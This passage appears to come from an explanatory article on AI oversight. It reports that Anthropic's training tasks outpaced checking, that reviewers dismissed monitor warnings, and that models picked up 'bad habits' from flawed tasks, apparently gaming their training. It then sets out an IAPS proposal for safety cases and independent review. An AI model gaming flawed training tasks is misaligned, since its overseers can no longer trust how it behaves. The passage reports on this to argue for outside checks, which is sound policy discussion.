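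The same post makes it harder to separate a fault in the model from a decision by the company. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Sometimes its automatic monitors flagged a bad task and human reviewers dismissed the warning. Anthropic suspects that problems like these contributed to its incidents. If so, the models' bad habits came partly from a decision about speed, and the repair also required the company to decide to stop adding tasks for a month.

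The need for technical work also leaves open who should judge it. When a car has faulty brakes, the manufacturer's engineers design the repair, but a regulator can order the recall and reject a repair that doesn't work. IAPS wants a similar division for AI. It would require developers to produce a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) before high-stakes deployment, and it would support independent checks of their safety research.

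Someone who thinks alignment is unsolved has a strong reason to want such checks, because a developer that can't reliably predict how its model will behave can't be sure its own fix has worked.
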